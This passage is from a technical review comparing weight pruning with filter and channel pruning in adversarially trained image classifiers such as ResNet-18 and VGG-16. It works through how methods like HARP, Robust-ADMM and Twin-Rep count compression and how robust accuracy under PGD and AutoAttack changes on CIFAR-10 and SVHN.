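Here $P(1-a_l, q^{(l)})$ is the score below which a fraction $1-a_l$ of the layer's scores fall. If $a_l$ is 0.1, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the layer's scores. HARP again uses the straight-through estimator to compute gradients, and it pools the gradients of all the layer's mask entries to update $r_l$.

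Nothing so far stops every layer from keeping everything, so HARP adds a penalty to the adversarial loss, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$. The two modes use different penalties:

$$H_{\text{weight}} = \max\Big\{\frac{N(\hat\theta)}{a_t\,N(\theta)} - 1,\; 0\Big\}, \qquad H_{\text{channel}} = \max\Big\{\frac{\mathrm{FLOPs}(\hat\theta)}{a_t\,\mathrm{FLOPs}(\theta)} - 1,\; 0\Big\}$$

$N$ counts the nonzero weights. Both penalties reach zero when the network meets its target, so HARP gains nothing by shrinking it further.

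Changing the penalty changes which layers HARP thins. In the earlier two-layer example, plan A thinned only the wide late layer. It met the 40% target for weights but not for operations, so its weight penalty is zero and its FLOPs penalty is 0.56. Plan B cut the narrow early layer hardest and met the target for operations but not for weights, so its FLOPs penalty is zero and its weight penalty is 0.21. Weight mode thus favours deletions in wide late layers, while channel mode gives large early feature maps more importance. Layer rates themselves affect robustness, so this redistribution may explain part of any difference in robust accuracy between HARP's two modes.

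The scores change too. Channel mode has one score per input channel, which HARP starts from the channel's summed weight magnitudes:

$$q_k = \eta\,\frac{\sum_{j \in k} |\theta_j|}{\max_{k'} \sum_{j \in k'} |\theta_j|}$$

The sum runs over all weights $j$ applied to input channel $k$, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor that depends on the layer's size. Summed magnitudes can rank groups differently from the sums of squares in Robust-ADMM. If the eight weights in the table above belonged to two input channels instead of two filters, the sums would be 1.3 and 1.6, and HARP would initially rank the group that Robust-ADMM deletes above the one it keeps. Training can then change this order.

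However, training gets less information about individual weights in channel mode. By the chain rule, the gradient for a channel's score is the sum of terms from all its weights (2,304 in the 256-channel layer), and terms of opposite sign cancel. A channel with both useful and harmful weights may therefore end up with a middling score, whereas weight mode could keep the useful weights and delete the harmful ones.

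Robust-ADMM ranks a channel by the filter that produces it, while HARP initially ranks it by the next layer's weights on it. The rankings can disagree because a filter with large weights can produce a channel that the next layer hardly uses.

The two modes also differ in a few settings. Zhao and Wressnegger start channel mode from the full network. For weight mode at 99% sparsity, they give an example that starts with only 10% of each layer's weights. They raise $\gamma$ in steps so that training favours robustness first and compression later. The steps are 0.01 for weights on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for channels. If $\gamma$ grows too slowly, the network never reaches its target.

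Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, ran HARP and HYDRA in both weight and channel modes and addressed a weakness the methods share. A slight change in scores near the threshold can flip many mask entries. S2AP therefore shifts the scores in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the update at the shifted scores, and then undoes the shift. This favours masks whose loss stays low when the scores change slightly. S2AP adds about 15% to the mask search time and works for either weights or channels.

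### Twin-Rep: training each weight as a product

Robust-ADMM and HARP add terms to the training loss to make the network sparse. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, leave the adversarial loss alone and change how training represents the weights. Their Twin-Rep stores each weight as a product of two trainable numbers:

$$\theta = W_1 \odot W_2$$

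Both factors have the shape of the original array, so a layer has twice as many parameters during training. After training, a single multiplication merges them, so the finished network is no larger than usual.

The product form drives unneeded weights to zero because the gradient for $W_1$ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $W_2$, and vice versa. Suppose the two factors of a weight are equally large, so that each has magnitude $\sqrt{|\theta|}$. For a small learning rate $h$, a gradient step then moves the weight by about $2h|\theta|$ times its ordinary gradient, and small weights barely respond to the loss. Li and colleagues also apply weight decay, which shrinks each factor by a fraction $h\lambda$ per step and hence the product by about $2h\lambda|\theta|$. If the loss gradient pushes the weight away from zero with strength $G$, its magnitude changes by about

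$$2h\,|\theta|\,(G - \lambda)$$

A weight of any size therefore keeps shrinking unless $G$ exceeds $\lambda$. With ordinary weight decay the change is $h(G - \lambda|\theta|)$, so the pull toward zero weakens as the weight shrinks, and many small but nonzero weights remain. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002. Their histogram of merged weights in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 spans about a millionth on either side of zero, compared with a tenth for ordinary weights.

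Pruning takes place once, after epoch 30 of 100. In weight mode, Li and colleagues keep the largest values of $|W_1 \odot W_2|$. In channel mode, they rank each output channel $i$ by the norm of its merged filter,

$$\|\theta_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{K}\sum_{q=1}^{K} \theta_{i,c,p,q}^2}$$

where $C$ is the number of input channels and $K$ the kernel width. This is the same ranking as in Robust-ADMM's filter projection. For the remaining 70 epochs, only the surviving weights or channels train.

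Twin-Rep makes individual weights tiny, but a filter can contain many tiny weights and still have a few large ones. Li and colleagues therefore designed a variant for channels, Channel-Rep, which replaces the entry-by-entry product with a matrix product:

$$\theta = W_1 W_2, \qquad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{D \times D}$$

$D$ is the number of output channels, and $W_2$ has the shape of the original weights, with one row per filter. Each filter of the merged layer is a weighted mixture of all $D$ filters in $W_2$. Because convolution is linear, the merged filter's output before the activation function is the same mixture of those filters' outputs. Deleting output channel $i$ removes one row of the product, but every remaining row can still combine all $D$ filters. In the 256-channel layer, Channel-Rep adds 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 for Twin-Rep.

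Ordinary training can produce any layer that either product can, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. Li and colleagues argue that Channel-Rep gathers information from all channels into those that survive. They support this with accuracy after pruning and do not measure the information directly.

On ResNet-18 they tested ordinary weights, Twin-Rep and Channel-Rep with both weight and channel pruning. Twin-Rep was the most robust after weight pruning in every test, and Channel-Rep was the best or tied for best after channel pruning. Using the best variant for each kind of pruning compares the two at their most robust, but the training method then differs along with the pruning pattern. Using ordinary weights for both is a better-controlled comparison, because training is identical for 30 epochs and only the deletion step differs, although neither network is then as robust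 as it could be.

### Residual connections tie channel choices together

In a plain network such as VGG-16, output channels can be removed from each layer independently, and only the next layer has to change to match. Residual networks (ResNets) are more constrained because each block adds the result of its layers, $F(x)$, to its input, $x$, channel by channel. $F(x)$ and $x$ must therefore have the same channels in the same order.

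Suppose pruning removes output channel 5 from the last layer of a block. The block's input still has a channel 5, which the addition passes on to later layers. The channel disappears only if pruning removes it from every layer that writes to it, including layers in earlier and later blocks that share the same running sum. Every layer that reads the channel must then drop the matching input weights.

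*DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) finds these groups automatically with two rules. The output of one layer and the input of the layer connected to it must lose the same channels. The input and output of a single operation must also lose the same channels if the operation handles each channel separately, as batch normalisation and addition do. A convolution's input and output are not linked in this way, because their channels are different dimensions of its weight array. The algorithm starts at one layer and follows these links until it finds no more, and everything it reaches forms one group.

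Passov, David and Netanyahu (2022), in *Gator*, found that ResNet-50's 53 convolutions and one fully connected layer form 37 groups. Of these, 32 lie inside blocks and link just two successive layers, as in a plain network. The other five link more layers, mostly along the path of the running sums. The largest, in the third of four stages, contains seven convolutions that write to the shared channels and seven that read them. In the standard ResNet-50, deleting one of this group's 1,024 shared channels removes 5,888 weights across 14 layers.

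ResNet-18, which robust-pruning papers use more often on CIFAR-10, has a larger share of coupled layers. Its blocks have two convolutions instead of three, and the output of the second is always added to the skip connection. By the same count, 12 of its 20 convolutions share their output channels with another layer, compared with 20 of 53 in ResNet-50.

Channels shared by several layers must also be ranked across all of those layers. Fang and colleagues point out that deleting a group does little harm only if all of its weights are unimportant. A score from a single layer cannot show that, because a channel may be nearly unused in five blocks and essential in a sixth. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) gives all coupled layers the same mask and computes each channel's importance from their combined gradients. Fang and colleagues note that adding up weight norms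 can mislead, because typical magnitudes differ between layers. They train the network so that all the weights in an unwanted group approach zero together.

Zhao and Wressnegger handle the problem more simply in HARP. For a convolution on a shortcut, the path that carries a block's input to the addition, they copy the rate from the connected input layer of the block instead of learning one. The two layers then keep the same number of channels but may choose different ones. If their choices differ, the preceding layer must still compute every channel that either of them reads, so the saving is smaller than the rates suggest.

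Weight masks avoid all of this because zeroing a weight leaves every array and feature map at full size. The additions still line up, and any weight in any layer can be removed. On a ResNet, switching from weights to channels therefore imposes two restrictions. The weights within a channel must be kept or removed together, and so must the matching channels in layers whose outputs are added. VGG-16 has no such additions, so it is the better test of the first restriction alone. A method can also avoid much of the coupling between layers by pruning only the channels inside blocks, but it then has to prune those more heavily to reach the same total.

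### What a compression figure counts in each mode

The same percentage often means different things when a method removes weights and when it removes channels. The last column below is based on the assumption that all layers shrink evenly, which makes the share of weights left roughly the square of the share of channels left.

| Method | Budget in weight mode | Budget in channel mode | Example in channel mode | Weights left |
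|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | Weights per layer | Filters per layer | Width 16 to width 4 | 6% |
| HARP | Weights in the whole network | FLOPs in the whole network | 4 times fewer FLOPs | 25% |
| Twin-Rep | Share of weights | Share of output channels | 70% of channels removed | 9% |

Li and colleagues test weight pruning at 70%, 90% and 99%, and channel pruning at 50%, 60% and 70%. At 70%, the weight-pruned network keeps 30% of its weights, while the channel-pruned network keeps about 9%, so the channel-pruned network is closest in size to the one with 90% of its weights removed. This match is only approximate on ResNet-18, because a channel deleted in only one layer of a coupled group remains in the running sum.

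In the *S2AP* experiments, Piras and colleagues prune weights to between 80% and 99% sparsity, and prune channels until the network needs 4 or 15 times fewer FLOPs. If all layers shrink evenly, the 15-fold reduction leaves about 7% of the weights, so the network's weight count falls between those of the 90% and 95% sparse networks.

The comparison in Robust-ADMM is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues label networks by a width factor, so a network of size 8 has half as many filters per layer as one of size 16 and about a quarter of its weights. They describe this step as reducing every layer by half, and use the same size labels for irregular pruning. Their description doesn't make clear whether irregular pruning from 16 to 8 keeps half of the weights or a quarter, which would match the narrower network. If it keeps half, the irregular network has about twice as many weights as the filter-pruned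 one it is compared with, and part of any advantage in robust accuracy comes from its size.

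## How much robust accuracy survives on CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues used Robust-ADMM to compare irregular, column and filter pruning on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They started from width 16 and pruned to widths 8, 4, 2 and 1. Irregular pruning kept the most accuracy, both on clean images and under PGD, filter pruning kept the least, and column pruning came in between.

Filter pruning lowered robust accuracy only slightly at first. The ResNet had 49.31% robust accuracy at full width, 48.00% at half width and 47.19% at quarter width, where about 6% of the weights remain. Robust accuracy then fell to 42.86% at an eighth and 37.99% at a sixteenth. Clean accuracy fell further over the same range, from 82.71% to 64.17%. Ye and colleagues chose which training epoch to report by its loss on the test images, so all these figures may be slightly too high.

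The gap in robust accuracy between irregular pruning and filter pruning depends on what the pruning percentages measure. Piras and colleagues list their smallest networks as 93.75% pruned in both modes, and report robust accuracies of 47% after irregular pruning and 39% after filter pruning for ResNet-18, and 45% and 35% for VGG-16. If the percentage counts weights in irregular mode and filters in filter mode, the irregular network keeps 6.25% of its weights and the filter-pruned one about 0.4%. The filter-pruned network that keeps about 6.25% of its weights would be the one at a quarter of the full width, which reaches 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on VGG-16 in the same paper. At equal numbers of weights, the gap would then shrink from 8 points to 3 on ResNet-18 and from 10 points to 4 on VGG-16. Ye and colleagues report 47.19% for the quarter-width ResNet, which would close the ResNet gap.

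### Gradual magnitude pruning

A simpler method gave a less clear-cut result in the same year. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2019) pruned adversarially trained networks in 40 small steps, with five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning after each. Each step removed either the smallest weights or, in a second version, the filters with the smallest summed magnitudes. The paper tested the pruned networks with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, which usually gives higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. Each cell shows robust accuracy, then clean accuracy.

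| Network | Share removed | Weights removed | Filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 43.3 / 81.6 | 43.3 / 81.6 |
| VGG16 | 50% | 41.4 / 80.9 | 45.3 / 80.5 |
| VGG16 | 75% | 40.8 / 80.2 | 47.6 / 78.5 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 39.8 / 78.4 | 41.6 / 69.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | None | 42.6 / 85.1 | 42.6 / 85.1 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 50% | 41.1 / 85.0 | 44.5 / 82.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 75% | 39.8 / 84.7 | 43.6 / 76.1 |
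| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 90% | 39.7 / 84.5 | 34.3 / 64.4 |

At 90% pruning, the filter-pruned VGG16 was slightly more robust than the weight-pruned one, but its clean accuracy was 9.4 points lower. The filter-pruned Wide-ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, was worse than its weight-pruned counterpart on both measures. With 75% of its filters removed, the Wide-ResNet had lost 9.0 points of clean accuracy but gained a point of robust accuracy. In an early experiment in the review by Pavlitska and colleagues, robust accuracy fell before clean accuracy, so neither measure reliably falls first.

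The gains in robustness over the dense networks are probably due more to weaknesses in those networks than to filter pruning. A VGG16 with half as many filters, trained from scratch, also beat the full network, reaching 44.9% robust accuracy, so the full network may have overfitted during adversarial training.

The percentages in the filter column refer to filters, so removing 50% of the filters leaves about as many weights as removing 75% of individual weights. At these levels, VGG16 has 45.3% robust accuracy with filter pruning and 40.8% with weight pruning, with almost equal clean accuracy. On the Wide-ResNet, filter pruning gives robust accuracy 4.7 points higher than weight pruning but clean accuracy 2.4 points lower.

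Sehwag and colleagues also measured robustness in a way that does not depend on the strength of an attack. They trained networks for verified robustness and counted the test images for which a verification program could prove that no perturbation within 2/255 changes the predicted label. On a convolutional network with 51.0% verified accuracy before pruning, removing 90% of the weights left 45.5%, and removing 90% of the filters left 35.5%. At more moderate compression, with about a quarter of the original weights left in both cases, gradual filter pruning performed about as well as weight pruning, with 47.5% verified accuracy versus 48.6% on the same network and 35.6% versus 35.3% on a second, all-convolutional network.

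### AutoAttack results at a nominal 90%

Piras and colleagues ran published pruning code on ResNet18 and VGG16 and tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. Four methods pruned both weights and filters: Robust-ADMM, HARP, Twin-Rep and PwoA. PwoA also uses ADMM to choose what to prune, but it fine-tunes by distillation, which trains the pruned network to imitate the robust dense one. The table shows each method's robust accuracy alongside that of the dense network it started from, except for Twin-Rep, which prunes during training and has no separate dense baseline in the benchmark.

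| Network | Method | Dense | 90% of weights removed | 90% structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Robust-ADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 37.30 |
| ResNet18 | HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 41.59 |
| ResNet18 | PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 28.56 |
| ResNet18 | Twin-Rep | – | 42.93 | 44.30 |
| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 41.59 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| VGG16 | HARP | 45.09 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 45.09 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
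| VGG16 | Twin-Rep | – | 41.84 | 42.14 |

With Robust-ADMM, HARP and PwoA, weight pruning kept 3.8 to 16.8 points more robust accuracy and 5.5 to 16.2 points more clean accuracy than filter pruning. For Robust-ADMM and HARP, the gap was wider on VGG16 than on ResNet18, even though VGG16 has no residual connections, which couple channels and restrict which ones can be removed. This coupling therefore cannot be the main reason that filter pruning did worse.

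With weight pruning, Robust-ADMM lost only 0.7 points of robust accuracy on ResNet18 and 1.7 on VGG16 compared with the dense networks. HARP appears to have lost more, but its losses are harder to interpret. On ResNet18, its robust accuracy fell by 4.1 points while its clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.38%, so some of the change may reflect a shift in the balance between the two. The dense figures are identical to those Zhao and Wressnegger report for networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. If the fine-tuning used a different objective, that alone could have shifted the balance.

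Zhao and Wressnegger kept the training objective the same throughout their own experiments. With ordinary PGD training, HARP removed 99% of the weights and left AutoAttack accuracy essentially unchanged, going from 45.30% to 45.58% on ResNet18 and from 42.12% to 42.48% on VGG16. At 99.9% sparsity, robust accuracy fell to 34.32% on ResNet18 and 32.16% on VGG16. With TRADES, pruning 99% of the weights with HARP lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points on ResNet18 and 2.4 on VGG16.

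The benchmark has only one network per setting. In Zhao and Wressnegger's repeated runs at 99% sparsity, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 typically varied by 0.2 to 0.9 points, so differences of less than a point mean little.

The gap is smaller when comparing the best method for each pruning pattern. At 90% sparsity, the best weight-pruned networks in the benchmark came from FlyingBird, which deletes and restores weights during adversarial training. They reached 46.49% robust accuracy on ResNet18 and 43.95% on VGG16, about two points above the best filter-pruned networks, which came from Twin-Rep.

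### What the 90% counts

Piras and colleagues define the pruning rate as the share of "parameters" removed, where a parameter may be a single weight or an entire filter. Taken literally, this definition means that a structured rate of 90% removes 90% of the filters and leaves about 1% of the weights, while weight pruning at the same rate leaves 10%.

The Robust-ADMM results support this reading. Piras and colleagues compare their structured networks with those of Ye and colleagues at 50%, 75% and 93.75%, which are the shares of filters removed when the width falls from 16 to 8, 4 and 1. Clean accuracy is a further check because it does not depend on the attack. At 75%, the benchmark's ResNet18 has 78.81% clean accuracy, close to the 78.85% that Ye and colleagues report with 75% of the filters removed. At 90%, it has 70.53%, which falls between the 71.80% and 64.17% that Ye and colleagues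 found with 87.5% and 93.75% of the filters removed.

HARP's rate is less certain because its channel mode prunes to a FLOPs target. If Piras and colleagues set that target to a 90% reduction, about 10% of the weights would remain, and the two HARP models in the table would be roughly the same size. If they chose the target equivalent to removing 90% of the filters, only about 1% of the weights would remain.

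If the structured rate counts filters, the benchmark's other settings allow a fairer comparison. Removing 75% of the filters leaves about 6% of the weights, close to the 5% left at 95% sparsity, and removing 90% leaves about as many weights as 99% sparsity.

| Network | Method | 75% of filters | 95% of weights | 90% of filters | 99% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Robust-ADMM | 40.79 | 42.56 | 37.30 | 37.21 |
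| ResNet18 | HARP | 42.09 | 45.69 | 41.59 | 45.50 |
| ResNet18 | PwoA | 37.85 | 41.25 | 28.56 | 28.95 |
| ResNet18 | Twin-Rep | 45.21 | 41.47 | 44.30 | 36.10 |
| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 37.74 | 38.44 | 31.79 | 31.30 |
| VGG16 | HARP | 39.14 | 41.21 | 35.62 | 42.02 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 24.91 | 26.39 | 18.39 | 15.43 |
| VGG16 | Twin-Rep | 42.77 | 40.81 | 42.14 | 38.49 |

Robust-ADMM's large gap between filter and weight pruning at equal nominal rates disappears when both leave about 1% of the weights. Filter pruning then leads in robust accuracy by 0.1 points on ResNet18 and 0.5 on VGG16, and clean accuracy is nearly the same. With PwoA, the two are similarly close on ResNet18, and filter pruning leads by 3 points on VGG16. When 5% or 6% of the weights are left, weight pruning leads by 0.7 to 3.4 points across these two methods.

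In HARP, weight pruning beats structured pruning whether the 90% structured network kept 1% or 10% of its weights. If it kept 1%, weight pruning at the same size (99% sparsity) is ahead by 3.9 points on ResNet18 and 6.4 on VGG16. If it kept 10%, weight pruning at 90% sparsity is ahead by 3.8 and 7.2 points. The gaps are similar because HARP loses little accuracy when weight sparsity rises from 90% to 99%.

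Robust-ADMM and PwoA, unlike HARP, prune every layer at the same rate, which is especially harmful at high sparsity. When Piras and colleagues pruned ResNet18 by magnitude alone to 99% sparsity, it kept 30.04% robust accuracy with equal layer rates and 36.98% with rates from LAMP, a formula that takes little compute to set each layer's rate from its weights. Weight pruning may therefore have nearly tied with filter pruning under Robust-ADMM because equal rates lowered its accuracy. Filter pruning could also gain from better layer rates, but HARP learns them for both types of pruning, and its weight pruning still keeps more robust accuracy.

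At a structured rate of 50%, robust accuracy on ResNet18 was 42.68% for Robust-ADMM, 42.73% for HARP, 44.79% for PwoA and 45.58% for Twin-Rep. On VGG16, the figures were 39.67%, 40.01%, 30.15% and 43.13%, in the same order. Robust-ADMM lost less than two percentage points on either network when it removed half of the filters. HARP's networks were less robust at the 50% structured rate than with 99% of their weights removed.

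### The Twin-Rep reversal

Twin-Rep is the only one of the four methods for which filter pruning gave higher robust accuracy than weight pruning at the same nominal rate. At 90%, the difference was 1.4 points on ResNet18 and 0.3 on VGG16, though the VGG16 difference is well within the variation between runs. The filter-pruned networks also had higher clean accuracy, by 2.0 and 0.9 points. If the structured rate counts filters, they had about a tenth as many weights as the weight-pruned networks.

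The paper that introduced Twin-Rep contains no such reversal. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary weights, with Twin-Rep, and with Channel-Rep, its variant for channels. The table lists robust accuracy first, then clean accuracy. The networks in its two pruned settings are about equal in size.

| Training | Dense | 90% of weights removed | 70% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
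| Ordinary weights | 51.1 / 81.5 | 48.2 / 78.0 | 37.1 / 69.7 |
| Channel-Rep | 50.1 / 81.6 | 48.2 / 79.8 | 47.7 / 77.4 |
| Twin-Rep | 50.0 / 81.2 | 49.3 / 78.8 | 45.9 / 74.5 |

With ordinary weights, channel pruning lowered robust accuracy by 11.1 points more than weight pruning did. With the best variant for each pattern, the difference was only 1.6 points, so a suitable training method can close most of the gap. The gap also grew quickly with compression. With ordinary weights, removing half of the channels left 47.4% robust accuracy, only 1.7 points below the similarly sized network with 70% of its weights removed. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the best variants reached 26.7% at 90% weight sparsity and 23.5% with 70% of channels removed.

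Several details suggest that the reversal in the benchmark comes from differences in training or counting. The filter-pruned networks may have used Channel-Rep, because Piras and colleagues give the original paper's result with half of the filters removed as 48.60%. This matches the Channel-Rep figure in that paper, where Twin-Rep scored 48.1%. If the networks did use Channel-Rep, the benchmark compares two training methods as well as two pruning patterns.

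The benchmark's weight-pruned networks also performed worse than the originals in the paper by Li and colleagues. At 99% sparsity, the benchmark's ResNet18 had 64.97% clean accuracy, compared with 76.2% in the paper. A stronger attack cannot explain this gap, because clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images. At 90% sparsity the gap was smaller (76.37% compared with 78.8%), but still larger than the 1.4-point lead in robust accuracy that needs explaining.

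The filter-pruned networks, by contrast, look surprisingly good for their nominal size. With 90% of its filters nominally removed, the benchmark's ResNet18 had 78.41% clean accuracy, a percentage point more than Li and colleagues got from Channel-Rep after removing 70%. Twin-Rep's pruning rate is the share of channels removed, but the benchmark's result would make more sense if its rate were the share of weights removed, because removing 90% of the weights requires removing only about 68% of the channels. The two 90% networks would then be the same size, and the reversal would be much less striking.

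A rough correction for the difference in attacks removes the reversal. Li and colleagues report 49.3% for the weight-pruned ResNet-18, measured with PGD. Switching to AutoAttack lowered the Channel-Rep result at 50% by 3.0 points and Twin-Rep's result on a VGG-16 at 90% sparsity by 4.3 points. Subtracting these drops from 49.3% gives 46.3% and 45.0%, both above the filter-pruned network's 44.30%. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that reparameterized training makes channel pruning competitive, but weak evidence that removing channels is better than removing weights.

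### A check on SVHN

Piras and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 findings on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs labelled by digit, again using AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust-ADMM has no filter-pruning results on SVHN.

| Network | Method | 90% of weights removed | 90% structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | HARP | 45.39 | 45.25 |
| ResNet18 | PwoA | 42.66 | 31.69 |
| ResNet18 | Twin-Rep | 46.72 | 45.10 |
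| VGG16 | HARP | 44.00 | 39.25 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 38.95 | 24.55 |
| VGG16 | Twin-Rep | 45.54 | 44.83 |

Weight pruning was ahead in all six comparisons, including both for Twin-Rep, though two of the margins were under one percentage point. At 99% sparsity, however, filter pruning at equal size was ahead in five of the six cases, if the structured rate counts filters. Its largest lead was for HARP on ResNet18, where 99% weight sparsity left 34.42% robust accuracy.

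Training on SVHN was too erratic for the size of these gaps to be very reliable. Twin-Rep's filter-pruned ResNet18 scored 37.33% at a pruning rate of 50% but 45.28% at 75%, although the larger network, pruned at 50%, should do at least as well. HARP's ResNet18 was more robust with 90% of its weights removed than before pruning, when it scored 42.08%. The SVHN results confirm the ranking at equal nominal rates and give further reason to doubt the Twin-Rep reversal, but they do not show which pattern is better at equal size.

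### Removing filters in one step

HYDRA, which learns which weights to keep, was much less successful at removing whole filters than individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues used it to remove half of VGG16's filters in one pruning step and then fine-tuned the network, robust accuracy under PGD fell from about 51% to 38.0%. Choosing the filters by magnitude instead left 34.7%. The same network kept 41.7% after HYDRA removed 99% of its individual weights, even though removing half the filters had left about 25% of the weights.

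This contrasts with the group's 2019 experiment, in which a VGG16 became two points more robust after losing half of its filters to magnitude pruning. The HYDRA experiments used extra training images and a stronger version of PGD, but those changes also applied to the dense network, so they cannot easily explain a 16-point drop. The most likely cause is the pruning schedule, since the earlier experiment removed filters over 40 rounds with 200 epochs of fine-tuning in all, while the later one removed them all at once and fine-tuned for 100 epochs. Filters may need a slower schedule than weights, which are the focus of most of the studies that Piras and colleagues cite for the view that one round works as well as several.

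Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARP, Robust-ADMM and HYDRA for channel pruning at equal FLOPs, testing VGG16 and ResNet18 under ten-step PGD. HYDRA lost much of its accuracy at only a twofold reduction in FLOPs. HARP and Robust-ADMM performed similarly up to a fourfold reduction, which removes about half of the channels in each layer. At tenfold and twentyfold reductions, Robust-ADMM lost more accuracy than HARP, so learning which layers to prune helps channel pruning mainly at high compression.

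The benchmark gives an estimate of how weight and filter pruning with Robust-ADMM compare at equal FLOPs. Robust-ADMM prunes all layers equally, so 90% weight sparsity cuts the number of multiplications tenfold. Filter pruning achieves the same reduction by removing about 68% of the filters, which is between the 50% and 75% that Piras and colleagues tested. At this point on ResNet18, weight pruning has 43.68% robust accuracy, and filter pruning should have between 40.79% and 42.68%. On VGG16, weight pruning has 39.92%, and filter pruning should have between 37.74% and 39.67%. Filter pruning would therefore be one to three points less accurate on ResNet18 and up to about two points less accurate on VGG16, much smaller gaps than the six and eight points at a nominal 90%.

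Comparing networks at equal GPU running time favours filter pruning more strongly. Going by the timings of Tuteja and colleagues, the weight-pruned ResNet18 would run at roughly the same speed as a dense network, with robust accuracy of 43.68% compared with 44.42% for the dense network. Removing half of the filters gives 42.68% robust accuracy and cuts the operations to about a quarter, and standard software can turn much of that reduction into faster running.

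## How the choice of attack changes the comparison

A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy, but this changes the gap between a weight-pruned network and a filter-pruned one only if it overstates one more than the other. For example, if the attack adds 6 points to the weight-pruned network and 3 to the filter-pruned one, the weight-pruned network's true lead of 5 points looks like 8.

Most published results could contain such errors. Piras and colleagues found AutoAttack results for only nine of the 26 robust pruning methods they surveyed, partly because some of the methods are older than AutoAttack. The other 17 papers relied mainly on PGD. Three of them, including one on grouped kernel pruning, ran it for fewer than ten steps. Even papers that use AutoAttack often apply it to only a few networks and test the rest with PGD.

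### PGD and AutoAttack on pruned networks

Piras and colleagues estimate the overstatement by comparing published PGD results with their own AutoAttack results. The table gives their figures for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Robust Bird, one of the methods in the table, finds a sparse network early in adversarial training and then trains only that network.

| Method | Removed | Published, PGD | Re-run, AutoAttack | Difference |
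|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | 93.75% of weights (re-run: 90%) | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.3 |
| Robust Bird | 90% of weights | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.7 |
| FlyingBird | 90% of weights | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.5 |
| Twin-Rep | 90% of weights | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.4 |
| Robust-ADMM | 50% structured | 45.00 | 42.68 | 2.3 |
| Robust-ADMM | 75% structured | 44.00 | 40.79 | 3.2 |
| Robust-ADMM | 93.75% structured (re-run: 90%) | 39.00 | 37.30 | 1.7 |
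| Twin-Rep | 50% structured | 48.60 | 45.58 | 3.0 |

Across both architectures, the published figures are higher than those from Piras and colleagues' tests, by about 3 to 6 points for weight pruning and 2 to 3 points for structured pruning. PGD therefore seems to favour weight pruning. But Robust Bird and FlyingBird have no structured version, so the two ranges partly compare different methods. Piras and colleagues also pruned new networks for their tests. The weight-pruned Twin-Rep network, which has the largest difference in the table, was worse than the original even on clean images.

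For Robust-ADMM, the gap between weight and structured pruning shrinks from 8 points under PGD to 6.4 under AutoAttack on ResNet18, and from 10 points to 8.1 on VGG16. The change in sparsity could explain all of this. A weight-pruned network loses little accuracy between 90% and 93.75% sparsity; the ResNet18 would fall from 43.68% to about 42.8%, by interpolation between the AutoAttack results at 90% and 95%. A filter-pruned network loses much more over the same range, if the structured rate counts filters. The PGD results of Ye and colleagues fall by almost five points between 87.5% and 93.75%, which suggests a loss of about three points from 90% and would leave the filter-pruned ResNet18 at about 34% under AutoAttack. With both kinds of pruning at 93.75%, the gap would then be between 8 and 9 points, no smaller than under PGD.

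Testing the same networks with both attacks avoids these problems. Zhao and Wressnegger did this for weight pruning, using ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. Among networks trained with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 4.8 points for the dense ResNet18 and by 4.7 to 5.1 points for four versions with 99% of their weights removed, each pruned by a different method. For VGG16, it overstated accuracy by 5.5 points for the dense network and 5.3 to 6.1 for the pruned ones. Pruning had little effect on the size of the overstatement, even though the four methods differed by eight to ten points in robust accuracy. The pruned networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was 86% to 90% of their accuracy under PGD. If the same ratio holds for filter pruning, an 8-point gap under PGD would be about 7 points under AutoAttack.

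The training objective matters more. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. After HARP removed 99% of its weights, a VGG16 trained with MART scored 51.03% under PGD, 3.2 points more than one trained with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the MART network scored 42.20% and the TRADES network 42.65%. Comparing pruning patterns under PGD can therefore be misleading if the two networks had different training objectives.

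PGD gave the wrong ranking of the pruning methods on SVHN. The table shows Zhao and Wressnegger's results for a ResNet18 trained with TRADES, before and after removing 99% of its weights. BCS-P chooses connections by random sampling during adversarial training. AutoPGD is AutoAttack's cross-entropy variant of PGD, run here with 50 steps and five restarts.

| Network | PGD, 10 steps | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
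|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.12 | 45.60 | 42.08 |
| HARP | 57.80 | 43.64 | 36.42 |
| BCS-P | 50.66 | 45.92 | 43.20 |
| HYDRA | 49.10 | 45.49 | 40.68 |
| Robust-ADMM | 40.92 | 37.81 | 32.95 |

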